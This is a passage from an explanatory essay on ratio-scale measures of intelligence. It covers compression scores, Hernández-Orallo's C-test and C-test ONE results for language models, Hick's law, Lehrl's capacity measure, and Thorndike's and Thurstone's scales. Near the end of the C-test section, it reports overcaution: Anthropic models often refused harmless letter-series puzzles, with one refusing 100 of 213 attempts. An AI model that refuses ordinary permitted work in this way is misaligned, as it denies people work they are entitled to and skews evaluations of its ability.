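| gzip | 322.6 | 2.58 | 101 seconds | 6.7 million |
| nncp v3.2 | 107.3 | 0.86 | 67 hours | 3,700 |
| tufazip | 105.4 | 0.84 | 7.3 days | 1,400 |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.4 | 0.71 | 49 hours | 5,100 |

Bytes saved per second are on a ratio scale, but lzv scores far higher than the rest on this measure, even though it compresses worst. As with Goertzel's formula, dividing gives high scores to systems that do very little, because the first few bits take the least computation to save.

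The Hutter Prize's organisers considered adding a penalty of one bit each time the running time doubles, an idea from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. A program that took 30 days would be penalised only 21 bits, or less than 3 bytes, more than one that took a second. With files of about 100 million bytes, this would make no practical difference. The organisers set fixed limits on time and memory instead, and do not allow graphics processors.

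Dividing by computation has the same effect as dividing by time. Suppose one language model has ten times as many parameters as another, so it does roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token, and it scores 0.55 bits per character instead of 0.60. It saves 7.45 bits per character instead of 7.40, so its savings per operation are about 90% lower. But if the floor is 0.5, the larger model has removed half of the smaller model's avoidable loss.

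*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* recommends a fixed computation budget, which avoids the division. But the size of the budget can change the winner. Of the five programs in the table, only lzv would finish within 10 seconds. With two minutes the best choice would be gzip, and with 50 hours it would be cmix-neif.

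## The difficulty of the hardest patterns solved, in bits

A compression score averages over easy and hard stretches of text, so it doesn't show how hard a pattern a system can solve. The C-test, published by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998, asks people to continue letter series of known difficulty. It grades each series by the length and running time of the program that generates it, regardless of who can solve it, just as a high-jump bar can be measured before anyone jumps. His 2026 successor to the test, Hernández-Orallo's C-test ONE, measures the ability of AI models in bits, and he explicitly calls this a ratio scale.

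### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

One C-test series of difficulty 9 begins a, d, g, j. The answer is m, because each letter comes three places after the one before. A series of difficulty 12 begins a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between a sequence that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that runs forwards two places at a time (a, c, e), so the answer is g.

The survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) connects the C-test to the view, held by some psychologists who believe in g, that intelligence is the ability to deal with complexity. If they are right, the most complex questions need the most intelligence, and a formal measure of complexity leads to a formal test of intelligence. The survey reports no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test by then.

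Early results with people fitted this view. Hernández-Orallo (2014) reports in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that people solved fewer series as the calculated difficulty rose, and that their results correlated with their IQ scores. Few people solved any series of difficulty 8 or higher.

The C-test's score adds up the results at every level of difficulty:

score = Σ h^e × (share of series at difficulty h answered correctly)

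The examiner chooses the exponent e. If e is 0, every level counts the same, and Hernández-Orallo points out that someone who solves everything up to difficulty 2h scores twice as much as someone who solves everything up to h. For example, a person who solves all series up to level 20 scores 20, and one who solves all series up to level 10 scores 10. If e is 1, the same two people score 210 and 55, a ratio of 3.8. "Twice as much" therefore depends on treating each level as an equal step, which needs a justification. The C-test's justification comes from how it calculates difficulty.

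### Why one more bit means twice the search

The C-test uses a quantity that Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, now known as Levin's Kt. It resembles Kolmogorov complexity but adds a charge for running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)

Here p is any program that prints x, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes. Suppose a 30-bit program prints a series in 1,024 steps. Its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its step count is 30 + 10 = 40 bits. If a 35-bit program prints the same series in 4 steps, its total is 35 + 2 = 37 bits, so the Kt of the series is at most 37 bits.

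Kt is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because it counts running time. Once a searcher has found a program with a score of 40 bits, it can stop any other program after 2⁴⁰ steps, since a program that runs longer must have a higher score. The searcher doesn't need to know whether the program would ever finish.

Adding the logarithm of the time, instead of the time itself, makes Kt match the work of a method called universal search, which runs all programs in rounds. In round k, it runs each program of length ℓ for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so in round 20 every 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and every 19-bit program gets 2. If no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most 2^k steps in total.

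A program of ℓ bits that needs τ steps finishes in round ℓ + log₂ τ, rounded up. The earlier rounds together take no more steps than that last one. Universal search therefore finds the program within about 2 × 2^ℓ × τ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of this number is ℓ + log₂ τ + 1. Each additional bit of Kt doubles the maximum length of the search, so a series with a Kt of 20 takes up to about 2 million steps, one with a Kt of 21 up to about 4 million, and one with a Kt of 22 up to about 8 million.

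Levin recalls being excited by Kolmogorov's work on complexity and noticing that a similar construction gave any search problem an algorithm that was optimal up to a constant factor. The theorem in his 1973 paper, as given in *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), also allows extra time that grows only moderately with the length of the input.

If the best program for some kind of puzzle is 50 bits long, universal search may take 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as long as that program. Theorists call this factor a constant because it stays the same as the puzzles get bigger. For a single letter series, however, the factor is most of the difficulty, and the theorem does not show that a clever solver would need anything like that much work.

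*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that the choice of reference machine matters here too. Legg and Hutter add that the invariance theorem applies to Kt only if the machines can simulate one another in linear time. A machine that takes ten times as many steps adds about 3.3 bits to every Kt value, while one that squares the number of steps doubles the part of Kt that comes from time.

### Series with only one reasonable answer

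A test taker may find a good rule that the examiner did not have in mind. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of the series a, b, b, c, c. The rule "the nth letter n times" continues it with c, and "one a, then every letter twice" continues it with d. Programs for the two rules have similar lengths, so the C-test excludes the series. It includes a, b, c, a at a low difficulty, because every short program that fits continues it with b.

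A series that passes this check is called unquestionable. Formally, all programs that fit the visible terms and are nearly as short as the shortest one must produce the same continuation. The examiner can often meet this condition by showing more terms, since a rival rule must then fit those too.

"Nearly as short" needs a limit, because anyone can make a rival to a rule by adding an exception, such as "the odd numbers, except that the next one is 4". C-test ONE sets the limit at the fewest bits such an exception can add, which is 20.6 on its main reference machine.

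### A language model as the reference machine

The original C-test ran its programs on a very simple computer with no built-in information about the world. Many people find the series "William I, William II, Henry I" easy to continue, but its program on such a computer is long because it has to spell out the names of the English kings.

C-test ONE replaces the simple computer with a language model and the programs with instructions in ordinary English. The length of a text is the number of bits the model would need to encode it, as in the previous section. "The kings and queens of England" takes few bits because it consists of a few common words, and a model that has learned the list can continue the series from that hint. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a small language model that reasons in text before answering. The alternatives are Qwen3-8B, from the same family, and Phi-4-reasoning.

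Building and using the test takes five steps:

1. Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule for a series. The program tells it how many facts the rule should draw on and how many operations it should apply.
2. The same model runs the rule several times without seeing its earlier work. The series is valid if the results agree.
3. Gemini also writes cheaper versions of the rule, and rival rules that fit the visible terms but then diverge. The examiner shows more terms, up to 60, until every rival costs over 20.6 bits more than the cheapest version of the true rule.
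4. The reference machine sees the visible terms with a hint and has to continue the series, usually by 20 terms. If some hint works, the series is certified. Its difficulty is the cost of the cheapest working hint plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the machine used.
5. The models being tested see the terms without a hint. They have three attempts, and an attempt counts only if all of the next five terms are right.

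One of the series cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. Its 13 visible terms begin "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and include only four tastes. The next term is umami. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B went back to sweet after the fourth taste. The 30.8-bit hint "basic tastes" also failed. The 31.6-bit hint "5 basic tastes" worked, after 1,184 tokens. Since log₂(1,184) is 10.2, the difficulty of the series is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits.

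The number of bits a hint takes depends on the visible terms, because the reference machine has already read them. Describing this whole series from scratch takes 131.5 bits, but most of the rule can be inferred from the 13 visible terms.

A much harder series uses the seven ball colours in snooker and begins "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The colours repeat, but calculating each number from its position takes several steps, such as squaring, adding digits and reversing them. Sixty visible terms reveal almost nothing about these steps. Qwen3-14B needed the full rule, which brought the difficulty to 302.9 bits. None of the models tested solved the series.

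### How twelve models did

Gemini produced 151 series, of which 107 were valid. Under Qwen3-14B, 71 of these were unquestionable and 51 were certified. Hernández-Orallo then tested 12 models, from small open ones to commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the models' success on the certified series.

| Difficulty in bits | Number of series | Success of all twelve models | Success of the six strongest |
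|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that every harder series had a lower success rate. It was −0.72 with Phi-4-reasoning as the reference machine and −0.53 with Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that a weak model can rate how hard puzzles are for much stronger ones, which a scale for future AI systems would need.

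The correlation of −0.79 is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because simpler measures do almost as well. Counting the characters in the shortest full description of each series gives −0.70, and leaving the time term out of the formula gives −0.78. Even a million tokens would add only 20 bits, so the difficulty of these series comes mostly from the number of bits in the hint.

To find a model's ability, Hernández-Orallo fitted an S-shaped curve to its results and read off the difficulty at which the model would succeed half the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, had an ability of 143 bits. For the ten models that the Epoch Capabilities Index covers, ability correlated at 0.87 with the index, which combines results from many other AI tests.

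### The ratio test

If abilities are on a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should only change the unit. Hernández-Orallo compares this with converting kelvin to rankine, a scale that also starts at absolute zero but has Fahrenheit-sized degrees. A temperature in rankine is 1.8 times the temperature in kelvin, with no added constant.

He therefore plotted, for each pair of reference machines, the 12 abilities under one against those under the other. The points lay close to straight lines, with correlations of at least 0.985. The lines had intercepts of +7, +1 and −3 bits, all within the margin of error of zero, and lines forced through the origin fitted almost as well. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, because the weaker model needs more bits to describe the same series.

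The next table shows six of the models. Its figures are approximate and come from the midpoint between the difficulties at which each model's curve passes two thirds and one third.

| Model tested | Ability under Qwen3-14B | Under Qwen3-8B | Under Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 143 | 205 | 142 |
| GPT-5 nano | 110 | 173 | 107 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
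| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9 | 11 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has 1.8, 2.0 or 1.9 times the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the reference machine. These ratios are close, and none of the other measures so far has passed a check like this. The ratios of GPT-5.6 Sol to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite vary more, at 2.1, 1.9 and 1.6.

Proportional abilities do not establish equal steps, though. If one machine's figures are 1.46 times another's, then squaring every figure makes them 1.46², or about 2.13, times the other's. The squared figures are still proportional and still start at zero, so they also pass the test. Under Qwen3-14B, GPT-5.6 Sol would then have 4.3 times the ability of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of 2.1 times. Cubes and square roots would pass too, so passing the test does not show which of these scales has equal steps.

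The test can exclude some scales. If we measured ability by the number of search steps instead of its logarithm, 10 and 20 bits would become about a thousand and a million steps, a ratio of 1,024. On a machine where the same abilities are 14.6 and 29.2 bits, the ratio would be about 25,000. Steps therefore fail the test, while bits pass because their ratio is 2 on both machines. This result depends on the factor of 1.46, which is a finding about these models and doesn't follow from the theory.

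Under the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes complexity by at most a constant number of bits, so the theory does not predict a factor. If the change were the same for every series, all abilities would shift by the same amount. That would preserve differences but not ratios, so bits would be on an interval scale, like Celsius. The theorem does not contradict the results, because it only limits the size of the change. The constant could be huge here, because a prompt that made Qwen3-8B behave exactly like Qwen3-14B would have to be extremely long, if one exists.

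Individual series also show that the reference machines differ in more than their unit. One series begins 2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 19 and is a running total of the prayer units in the five daily Islamic prayers. Another lists the pay grades of American military officers, which begin o-1, o-2. The prayer series has a difficulty of 12 bits and the pay-grade series 66 under Qwen3-14B, but the figures are 103 and 8 under Phi-4-reasoning. A change of unit could not reverse which series is harder. The machines still give similar results for models because an ability depends on many series, so much of the difference between machines averages out.

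### Where the zero and the top of the scale come from

Most of the evidence for a common zero comes from two models that fail almost everything, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their abilities are near zero under every machine, so the fitted lines pass close to the origin. Without them, the correlations are between 0.94 and 0.98 and the lines are still compatible with a common zero, but the margins of error are wider. The other ten models all have abilities above 75 bits, far from zero.

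No certified series has a difficulty of zero. Even when the reference machine needs no hint, it has to write out the answer, and those tokens add at least 7 bits. Hernández-Orallo therefore added invented results to each model's data, in which the model always solves a zero-bit series. He added twice as many of these as there were real series. Leaving them out changes the ability estimates by at most 6 bits under Qwen3-14B, which matters little for GPT-5.6 Sol but could matter a lot for a model with an ability of 9 bits.

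For the six strongest models, the comparison with Qwen3-8B relies on extrapolation. Its hardest certified series has a difficulty of 190 bits, and these models' fitted abilities are all at or above that. The fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 50% success at 239 bits, where there are no series to test it. The comparison with Qwen3-14B avoids this problem because its series go up to 380 bits, but only ten of them are above 190.

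These difficulties are upper limits, because an untried hint with fewer bits might also work. One series is made by spelling each month's name backwards, keeping the first three letters and adding the month's number (yra1, yra2, hcr3). The hint "Month names reversed" worked and has 39.5 bits. "Months reversed" has 38.0 bits and would probably have worked too, but the program did not try it. The difficulties of two of the ten hardest series seem badly overestimated. Their hints list ordinary facts, and the six strongest models solved both series on most attempts.

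### Whose effort the bits describe

In C-test ONE, too, each extra bit doubles the search if the searcher tries hints in order of their probability under the reference machine. A 31.6-bit hint has a probability of about one in 3 billion. At 1,184 tokens per try, about 3 billion tries would take nearly 4 trillion tokens for the series with the five tastes.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved that series on all three attempts, each limited to 16,000 tokens, so it obviously did not search through billions of hints. As with bits of optimization, the steps are equal for a blind searcher, because each extra bit doubles its work. They would also be equal for the models if each extra bit doubled their work, but the results do not show that it does.

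The fitted curves give some reason to doubt that bits are equal steps of difficulty. Under Qwen3-14B, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite falls from two thirds to one third over 35 bits, from 59 to 94. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same fall takes 61 bits, from 129 to 190. An extra 35 bits therefore lowers the weaker model's success rate more. In both cases the difficulty rises by about half, so equal percentage increases in bits may be closer to equal steps than equal numbers of bits are. The invented results at zero bits could explain part of this pattern, since they pull every curve up to full success at the same point.

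A short rule can also be very hard to find. Hernández-Orallo mentions series made with a hash, a standard procedure that scrambles data until it looks random. The rule fits on one line and runs quickly, but the terms give the solver no clue to it. The definition of difficulty does not protect the test from such series, but they are unlikely to enter it because the reference machine is a language model that cannot calculate hashes by itself.

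The check for rival rules also missed simpler readings of three of the 51 certified series. One of these series combined Greek letters with the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The five visible terms were all below 10, so a solver could not know that only the last digit counted. Removing the three series strengthens the correlation between difficulty and success to −0.84.

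### From letter series to general intelligence

C-test ONE consists entirely of sequences. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* had already criticised the original C-test because nothing in it responds to what the test taker does. A person who finds patterns well may still plan badly, and a score of 160 bits at continuing sequences does not measure planning. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to small games, with difficulty based on the complexity of the simplest adequate way to play. This would differ from universal intelligence, which weights an environment by its own complexity, because a complicated game can have a very simple winning strategy.

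The test also favours people who know English and Western culture. Its themes include nursery rhymes, the American states and British titles of nobility. Someone who has never heard of them would need more information to solve the same series, whatever their reasoning ability. Other reference machines could include other languages and cultures, but each would give its own difficulty values.

Finally, the scores count every missing answer as a failure. Anthropic's models often refused to answer, perhaps because some series looked like attempts to get around their safety rules. In a first run, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts. Hernández-Orallo then used versions that pass refused requests to another model, which seems to have supplied about two fifths of the answers listed under Fable's name. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens without answering on 73 of its 213 attempts. Leaving out the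 Anthropic models' missing answers does not change the correlation of −0.79, but the refusals were mostly on the harder series, so they could lower those models' estimated abilities. The models' figures in bits therefore reflect safety rules and token limits as well as reasoning.

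## Human processing speed, in seconds and bits per second

A model's ability on C-test ONE depends on which language model serves as the reference machine. But a second is the same for everyone, so some psychologists have tried to measure intelligence by how quickly people process information.

### Seconds per bit

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick published experiments in which people watched up to ten lamps, each with its own key. When a lamp lit up, they pressed its key as quickly as they could. Their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. If n lamps are equally likely, a flash carries log₂ n bits, so Hick's law is

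reaction time = a + b × log₂ n

Here a is the time it takes to see a light and press a key when there is nothing to choose, and b is the extra time per bit. Going from two lamps to four adds one bit, as does going from four to eight, so each change adds b seconds.

Pahud, Rammsayer and Troche (2018), in *Elucidating the Functional Relationship Between Speed of Information Processing*, gave a similar task to 240 people aged 17 to 32. A plus sign appeared in one of several rectangles on a screen, and participants pressed the matching button. The average reaction time was 251 milliseconds with one rectangle, 307 with two and 380 with four. The first bit therefore added 56 milliseconds and the second added 73, an average of about 65 milliseconds per bit.

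That is about 15 bits per second. Dividing the 2 bits of the hardest condition by the full 380 milliseconds gives only 5.3 bits per second, because that time also includes seeing the sign and pressing the button. The two methods can also rank people differently. Suppose Carla needs 200 milliseconds plus 80 per bit, and David needs 300 plus 40 per bit. With four rectangles, or 2 bits, Carla responds in 360 milliseconds and David in 380, so she is faster, although he processes each bit in half the time.

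A person's time per bit also depends on the task. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) reports that reaction time rose by only 32 milliseconds per bit when people responded to sequences of stimuli, about half the figure from Pahud and colleagues. Reaction times still varied when every step in the sequence carried the same number of bits.

### A measure without a norm group

The idea that quick or sharp senses reveal intelligence is more than a century old. In 1904 Spearman claimed that sensory discrimination and general intelligence were almost perfectly correlated, but other researchers could not replicate his result, according to Vernon (1987) in *Speed of Information Processing and Intelligence*.

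Jensen later became a leading advocate of mental chronometry, the measurement of how long mental processes take. He saw its physical scale as a major advantage over IQ. An average reaction time of 300 milliseconds means the same in any country or century. If a child's reaction time falls from 600 to 300 milliseconds, it has halved, regardless of how other children of the same age perform.

Jensen was right that reaction time is on a ratio scale. However, its zero means an instant response, not an absence of ability, and nobody can get near it because human physiology keeps reaction times above about 100 milliseconds. Dividing 1 by the time in seconds gives responses per second, so that higher numbers are better. This scale also has a true zero, the score of a person who never responds.

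Someone who is twice as fast in seconds per response is also twice as fast in responses per second, but equal improvements on one scale can be unequal on the other. Cutting response time from 500 to 400 milliseconds saves as much time as cutting it from 300 to 200. In responses per second, the first improvement adds 0.5 and the second adds 1.67, so even for speed alone, we have to choose which improvements to call equal.

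### Speed multiplied by memory

In 1990 Siegfried Lehrl and Bernd Fischer proposed a measure of intelligence based on information theory. Their basic information psychological parameter is the time a person needs to process one bit. They combined speed with the duration of short-term storage, the time for which information stays available without rehearsal:

capacity in bits = speed in bits per second × duration in seconds

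Suppose a woman reads 20 random letters aloud in 6 seconds. A letter chosen from 26 carries 4.7 bits, so she processes 94 bits at 15.7 bits per second, or 64 milliseconds per bit. If information stays available to her for 5 seconds, her capacity is about 78 bits.

This capacity is on a ratio scale, and calculating it requires no norm group. The choice of formula still affects who ranks higher. Someone with a speed of 20 bits per second and a duration of 4 seconds has a capacity of 80 bits, while someone with 15 bits per second and 5 seconds has 75. If we multiplied speed by the square of the duration instead, they would score 320 and 375, reversing their order. That scale would also have a true zero, so a true zero does not show that multiplying speed by duration is the right formula.

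The word "capacity" is also misleading, because the 78 bits are better understood as what the woman can process in 5 seconds than as what she can store. If she could store any 78 bits, she could repeat 78 binary digits or 23 ordinary digits after hearing them once. Most people can repeat only about seven ordinary digits, which carry 23 bits. The psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1956 that this limit depends much more on the number of items than on the bits in each.

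In *Basic cognitive processes of intelligence*, Frischkorn (2018) criticises a more general habit of treating a measurement as if it were the mental process behind it. For example, researchers often take the number of items a person recalls to be the capacity of short-term memory. Frischkorn argues that a measure is valid only if differences in the process cause the differences in the measurement, and that researchers need a model of how this happens.

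Lehrl and his colleagues built a short test, known as the KAI, to measure processing speed and storage. Heer (1999), in *Die Anwendbarkeit des Kurztests für allgemeine Intelligenzparameter*, later used it to study mental slowing in patients with Parkinson's disease, which also slows movement. Heer lists the influence of movement on the results as one of the problems with a computer version of the test. If a patient's hands slow down but their thinking does not, a timed test that requires pressing keys will still show fewer bits per second.

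The KAI's original German title called it a short test of general intelligence. A 1991 revision kept the initials but described it as a test of basic quantities of information processing, which is more accurate.

### How closely speed tracks intelligence

Faster people tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *Decomposing the relationship between mental speed and mental abilities* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2015) cites Sheppard and Vernon's review of 172 studies, which found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and measures of mental speed such as reaction time. The correlation is negative because shorter times go with higher scores, and its size means that differences in time account for about 6% of the variation in intelligence scores. In Jensen's 1987 review of 26 studies with 2,317 participants, a combination of several measures from Hick's task accounted for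 25% of the variation in IQ.

The slope in Hick's law usually correlates much more weakly with intelligence than average reaction time does, even though it looks like the purest measure of thinking speed because it leaves out the time needed to see the light and press the key. Pahud and colleagues point to a statistical cause. If a few lucky guesses make someone's time with one rectangle too short, that same error makes the fitted line both start too low and rise too steeply.

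Pahud and colleagues used a method that avoids this problem. They found that the part of reaction time that grew with the number of choices was mainly related to reasoning, which they tested with tasks such as number sequences and analogies, while the constant part was unrelated to it. This supports the idea behind the slope, but the slope may still mix several processes. Schubert and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 40 people during three simple tasks, including Hick's, and found that harder versions of a task changed several stages of processing. Subtracting the easy version's time from the hard version's therefore does not isolate one stage.

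Rammsayer and Troche (2016) report that intelligence is usually related slightly more closely to how much a person's reaction times vary than to their average, so the average may not be the best summary either. This variation is also measured in milliseconds and has a true zero, but someone could be twice as fast as another person on average without being half as variable.

Studies that estimate latent variables find much stronger links. A latent variable represents what several measurements have in common, with random error removed. Some of these studies use the diffusion model, which treats a decision as a build-up of evidence to a threshold. The model separates the speed of the build-up, called the drift rate, from caution, since a careful person may wait for more evidence and respond slowly despite a high drift rate.

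Schubert and colleagues cite a study of university students in which a latent drift rate correlated at 0.79 with reasoning ability. In another study, the correlation with intelligence ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 across three age groups. These correlations are positive because a higher drift rate means faster processing.

Results from brain recordings are less consistent. A 2005 review of 23 studies with more than 2,400 people found no consistent link between intelligence and how soon the brain responds to a stimulus. Most of those studies used tasks on which even people's behaviour was unrelated to intelligence. The conference abstract *Basic cognitive processes of intelligence*, which has the same title as Frischkorn's thesis, cites later work by Schubert, Hagemann and another researcher that found a correlation of −0.89. The stronger results suggest that speed and intelligence may be closely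 related once researchers remove measurement error, but the results vary too much to treat −0.89 as settled.

The strong latent correlation of −0.89 does not show how many milliseconds correspond to a given amount of intelligence, because latent variables, including g, have only a conventional zero and unit.

### Ten bits per second

Information rates can also describe activities much longer than a key press. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. The senses gather around a billion bits per second, about 100 million times as much.

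| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English from a manuscript | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of 52 cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

The typist is an expert, and the other three rows come from record performances. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, which gives the 65 bits. Zheng and Meister give higher rates for reading (28 to 45 bits per second) and speech (39), although they note that the speech figure still includes some redundancy. They consider many of their estimates reliable to within a factor of two, which is precise enough to compare behaviour with the senses but not to compare one person with another.

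The number of bits depends on which differences in behaviour count. A camera that measured someone's toe-scratching to the nearest micron would record far more bits than one that measured it to the nearest centimetre. Zheng and Meister decide which differences count by specifying a task. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts but a one-millisecond difference in timing does not.

Even with a fixed task, the rate depends on how predictable the material is. An expert typist presses ten keys per second, and Zheng and Meister count each character of English as about 1 bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character would give 6 to 13 bits per second for the same typist. A better predictor of English could lower the estimate even if the typist did not change. Counting every letter as 4.7 bits would give 47 bits per second, but typists slow down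 sharply when typing random characters.

The main dispute is over whether to exclude unconscious processing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks, but added that including unconscious processes such as those used in walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a fuller version of this objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. A count based only on a walker's choice of route would miss the constant adjustments of many muscles that keep the walker from falling.

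*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article about devices that connect brains to computers, adds that the existing estimates all come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed interface. The limit of about 10 bits per second may therefore not hold for every connection between a brain and a machine. Zheng and Meister expect that it would, and predict that someone with a brain implant would communicate at about the same rate as someone using a telephone.

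Sauerbrei's objection is convincing if the aim is to measure everything a brain does, but it matters less for general intelligence, which mostly concerns deliberate thought. Even for deliberate thought, Zheng and Meister's estimate is a rate of output, and a high rate does not require much intelligence. They calculate that a single cortical neuron can also transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person.

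### From twice as fast to twice as intelligent

Measuring processing speed in bits per second can give people lower scores for taking time to think. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 moves produces at most 5 bits, which is less than 0.01 bits per second. Someone pressing keys in response to lamps produces about 5 bits per second, at least 500 times as much. The rate does not depend on how good the chess move is or how hard it was to find.

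Reaction times would also be a poor way to compare people with machines. An electronic circuit that connects four light sensors to four switches could respond in a millionth of a second. It would be about 380,000 times as fast as the average person in the study by Pahud and colleagues, but it could do nothing else.

Comparing only people avoids this absurd result, but it doesn't justify treating a ratio of speeds as a ratio of intelligence. With four rectangles, the fastest person in that study took 263 milliseconds on average and the slowest took 624. The first was 2.4 times as fast, but we can't conclude that they were 2.4 times as intelligent. Similarly, children's foot length is on a ratio scale and correlates with reading ability, since both increase with age, but a child whose feet are twice as long does not read twice as well.

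Processing speed is probably more closely related to intelligence than foot length is, because quick processing can help with reasoning itself. How much it helps depends on the test. If a man's thinking became twice as fast but did not otherwise change, he might get almost twice as many answers right on a long test of easy sums with a strict time limit. His score on an untimed vocabulary test would stay the same, because thinking faster would not teach him new words.

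Researchers can calculate a speed measure without IQ, using only a clock and a count of bits. But if the evidence that it measures intelligence, and not just the speed of reading letters, consists of correlations with intelligence tests, that evidence still depends on those tests. Converting bits into an IQ would also bring back the norm group and IQ's arbitrary spacing.

A measure can become independent of the standard first used to check it. People could check early thermometers against their sense of touch, but physics later defined temperature without reference to how warm anything felt. Processing speed could similarly become independent of IQ if a theory used milliseconds per bit to predict which new problems a person could solve. Without such a theory, if an outstanding mathematician had slow reactions, we would doubt the speed measure before doubting the mathematician's intelligence.

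## Odds of success on test items and in contests

Instead of timing people, some psychologists have tried to turn right and wrong answers into equal units of ability.

### Thorndike's scale from 23 to 43

In the 1920s, Thorndike and colleagues complained that nobody could say whether the average twelve-year-old had 1.25, 2 or 10 times the intellect of the average six-year-old. They spent three years trying to build a scale that allowed such comparisons.

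They assembled 17 sets of questions, labelled A to Q in order of difficulty. Each set had 40 questions on sentence completion, arithmetic, vocabulary and following directions, and a person passed a set by getting at least 20 right. The share of a group that passed determined the set's position on the scale. If 84% of ninth-grade pupils passed, and ability in that grade followed a normal curve, the set lay one standard deviation below the grade's average. The unit was the standard deviation of ability among ninth-graders.

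Set A was far too easy for ninth-graders, so Thorndike and colleagues also tested other groups, including adults with a mental age of three. They could then put two groups that had taken the same sets on one scale. Some of these links were weak. For one group, three comparisons gave spreads of 1.09, 1.22 and 0.17 units, and they used the average, 0.83.

To find the scale's zero, Thorndike and colleagues asked 40 psychologists to rank 56 very easy tasks by the intellect each required. The easiest included keeping something sweet in one's mouth, which probably takes no learning, and not trying to pull off one's own fingers or toes, which very dull animals can learn. They put zero between these two. The more the psychologists agreed on which of two tasks was harder, the farther apart the tasks were placed. The distance from zero up to set A came out at 4.35 times the distance from A up to set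 C. Since A and C were about 5.3 units apart, A had a difficulty of 23. Q, the hardest set, had a difficulty of 43.

On this scale, the ablest college graduates have less than twice the intellect of adults with a mental age of three. Thorndike and colleagues expected critics to find this preposterous, and admitted that A's value of 23 might be 13, 10 or even lower. If it were 10, Q would be at 30, three times as high as A instead of 1.9 times. The method also assumes that a given amount of disagreement among psychologists represents the same difference in difficulty near zero as between A and C, which nobody had checked. Thorndike and colleagues suggested replacing the psychologists' opinions with a graded series of tests for earthworms, fish, rats, dogs and chimpanzees, but they had no time to create it.

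They defended the ratio by saying that it described only the height of an intellect. Harder levels contain more possible tasks, they argued, so a mind twice as high as another might master 20, 200 or 2,000 times as many. That may be true, but the scale then gives two very different answers to how many times as intelligent one person is as another.

### Thurstone's zero before birth

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone objected to a common way of building educational scales. Thurstone, in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, argued that a group's spread cannot serve as a fixed unit because it changes from one age to another. His own method, from *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, estimates how much it changes. It assumes that ability at each age roughly follows a normal curve, and that a question has the same position on the scale whoever answers it. For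 two age groups, this gives

M₁ + x₁σ₁ = M₂ + x₂σ₂

M is a group's average ability, σ is its standard deviation, and x is the question's distance from the group's average in standard deviations.

Suppose that 50% of eight-year-olds and 84% of ten-year-olds answer one question correctly, while 16% and 58% answer a harder one correctly. If we give the eight-year-olds an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the questions lie at 0 and 1. For the ten-year-olds, the same questions lie 1 and 0.2 standard deviations below their own average. On the eight-year-olds' scale, the ten-year-olds must therefore have an average of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so the older children are more able on average and vary more.

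Thurstone (1928), in *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement*, used this pattern to look for a zero. According to Martin (1997), in *La mesure en psychologie (1900-1930)*, Thurstone found that the standard deviation rose linearly with the average, and he extended the line down to where the standard deviation would be zero. In the example above, this point is at −5, which puts the eight-year-olds 5 units above zero and the ten-year-olds 6.25. Thurstone then worked out the age at which the average child would be at zero. On several tests, that age was at birth or up to a few months before.

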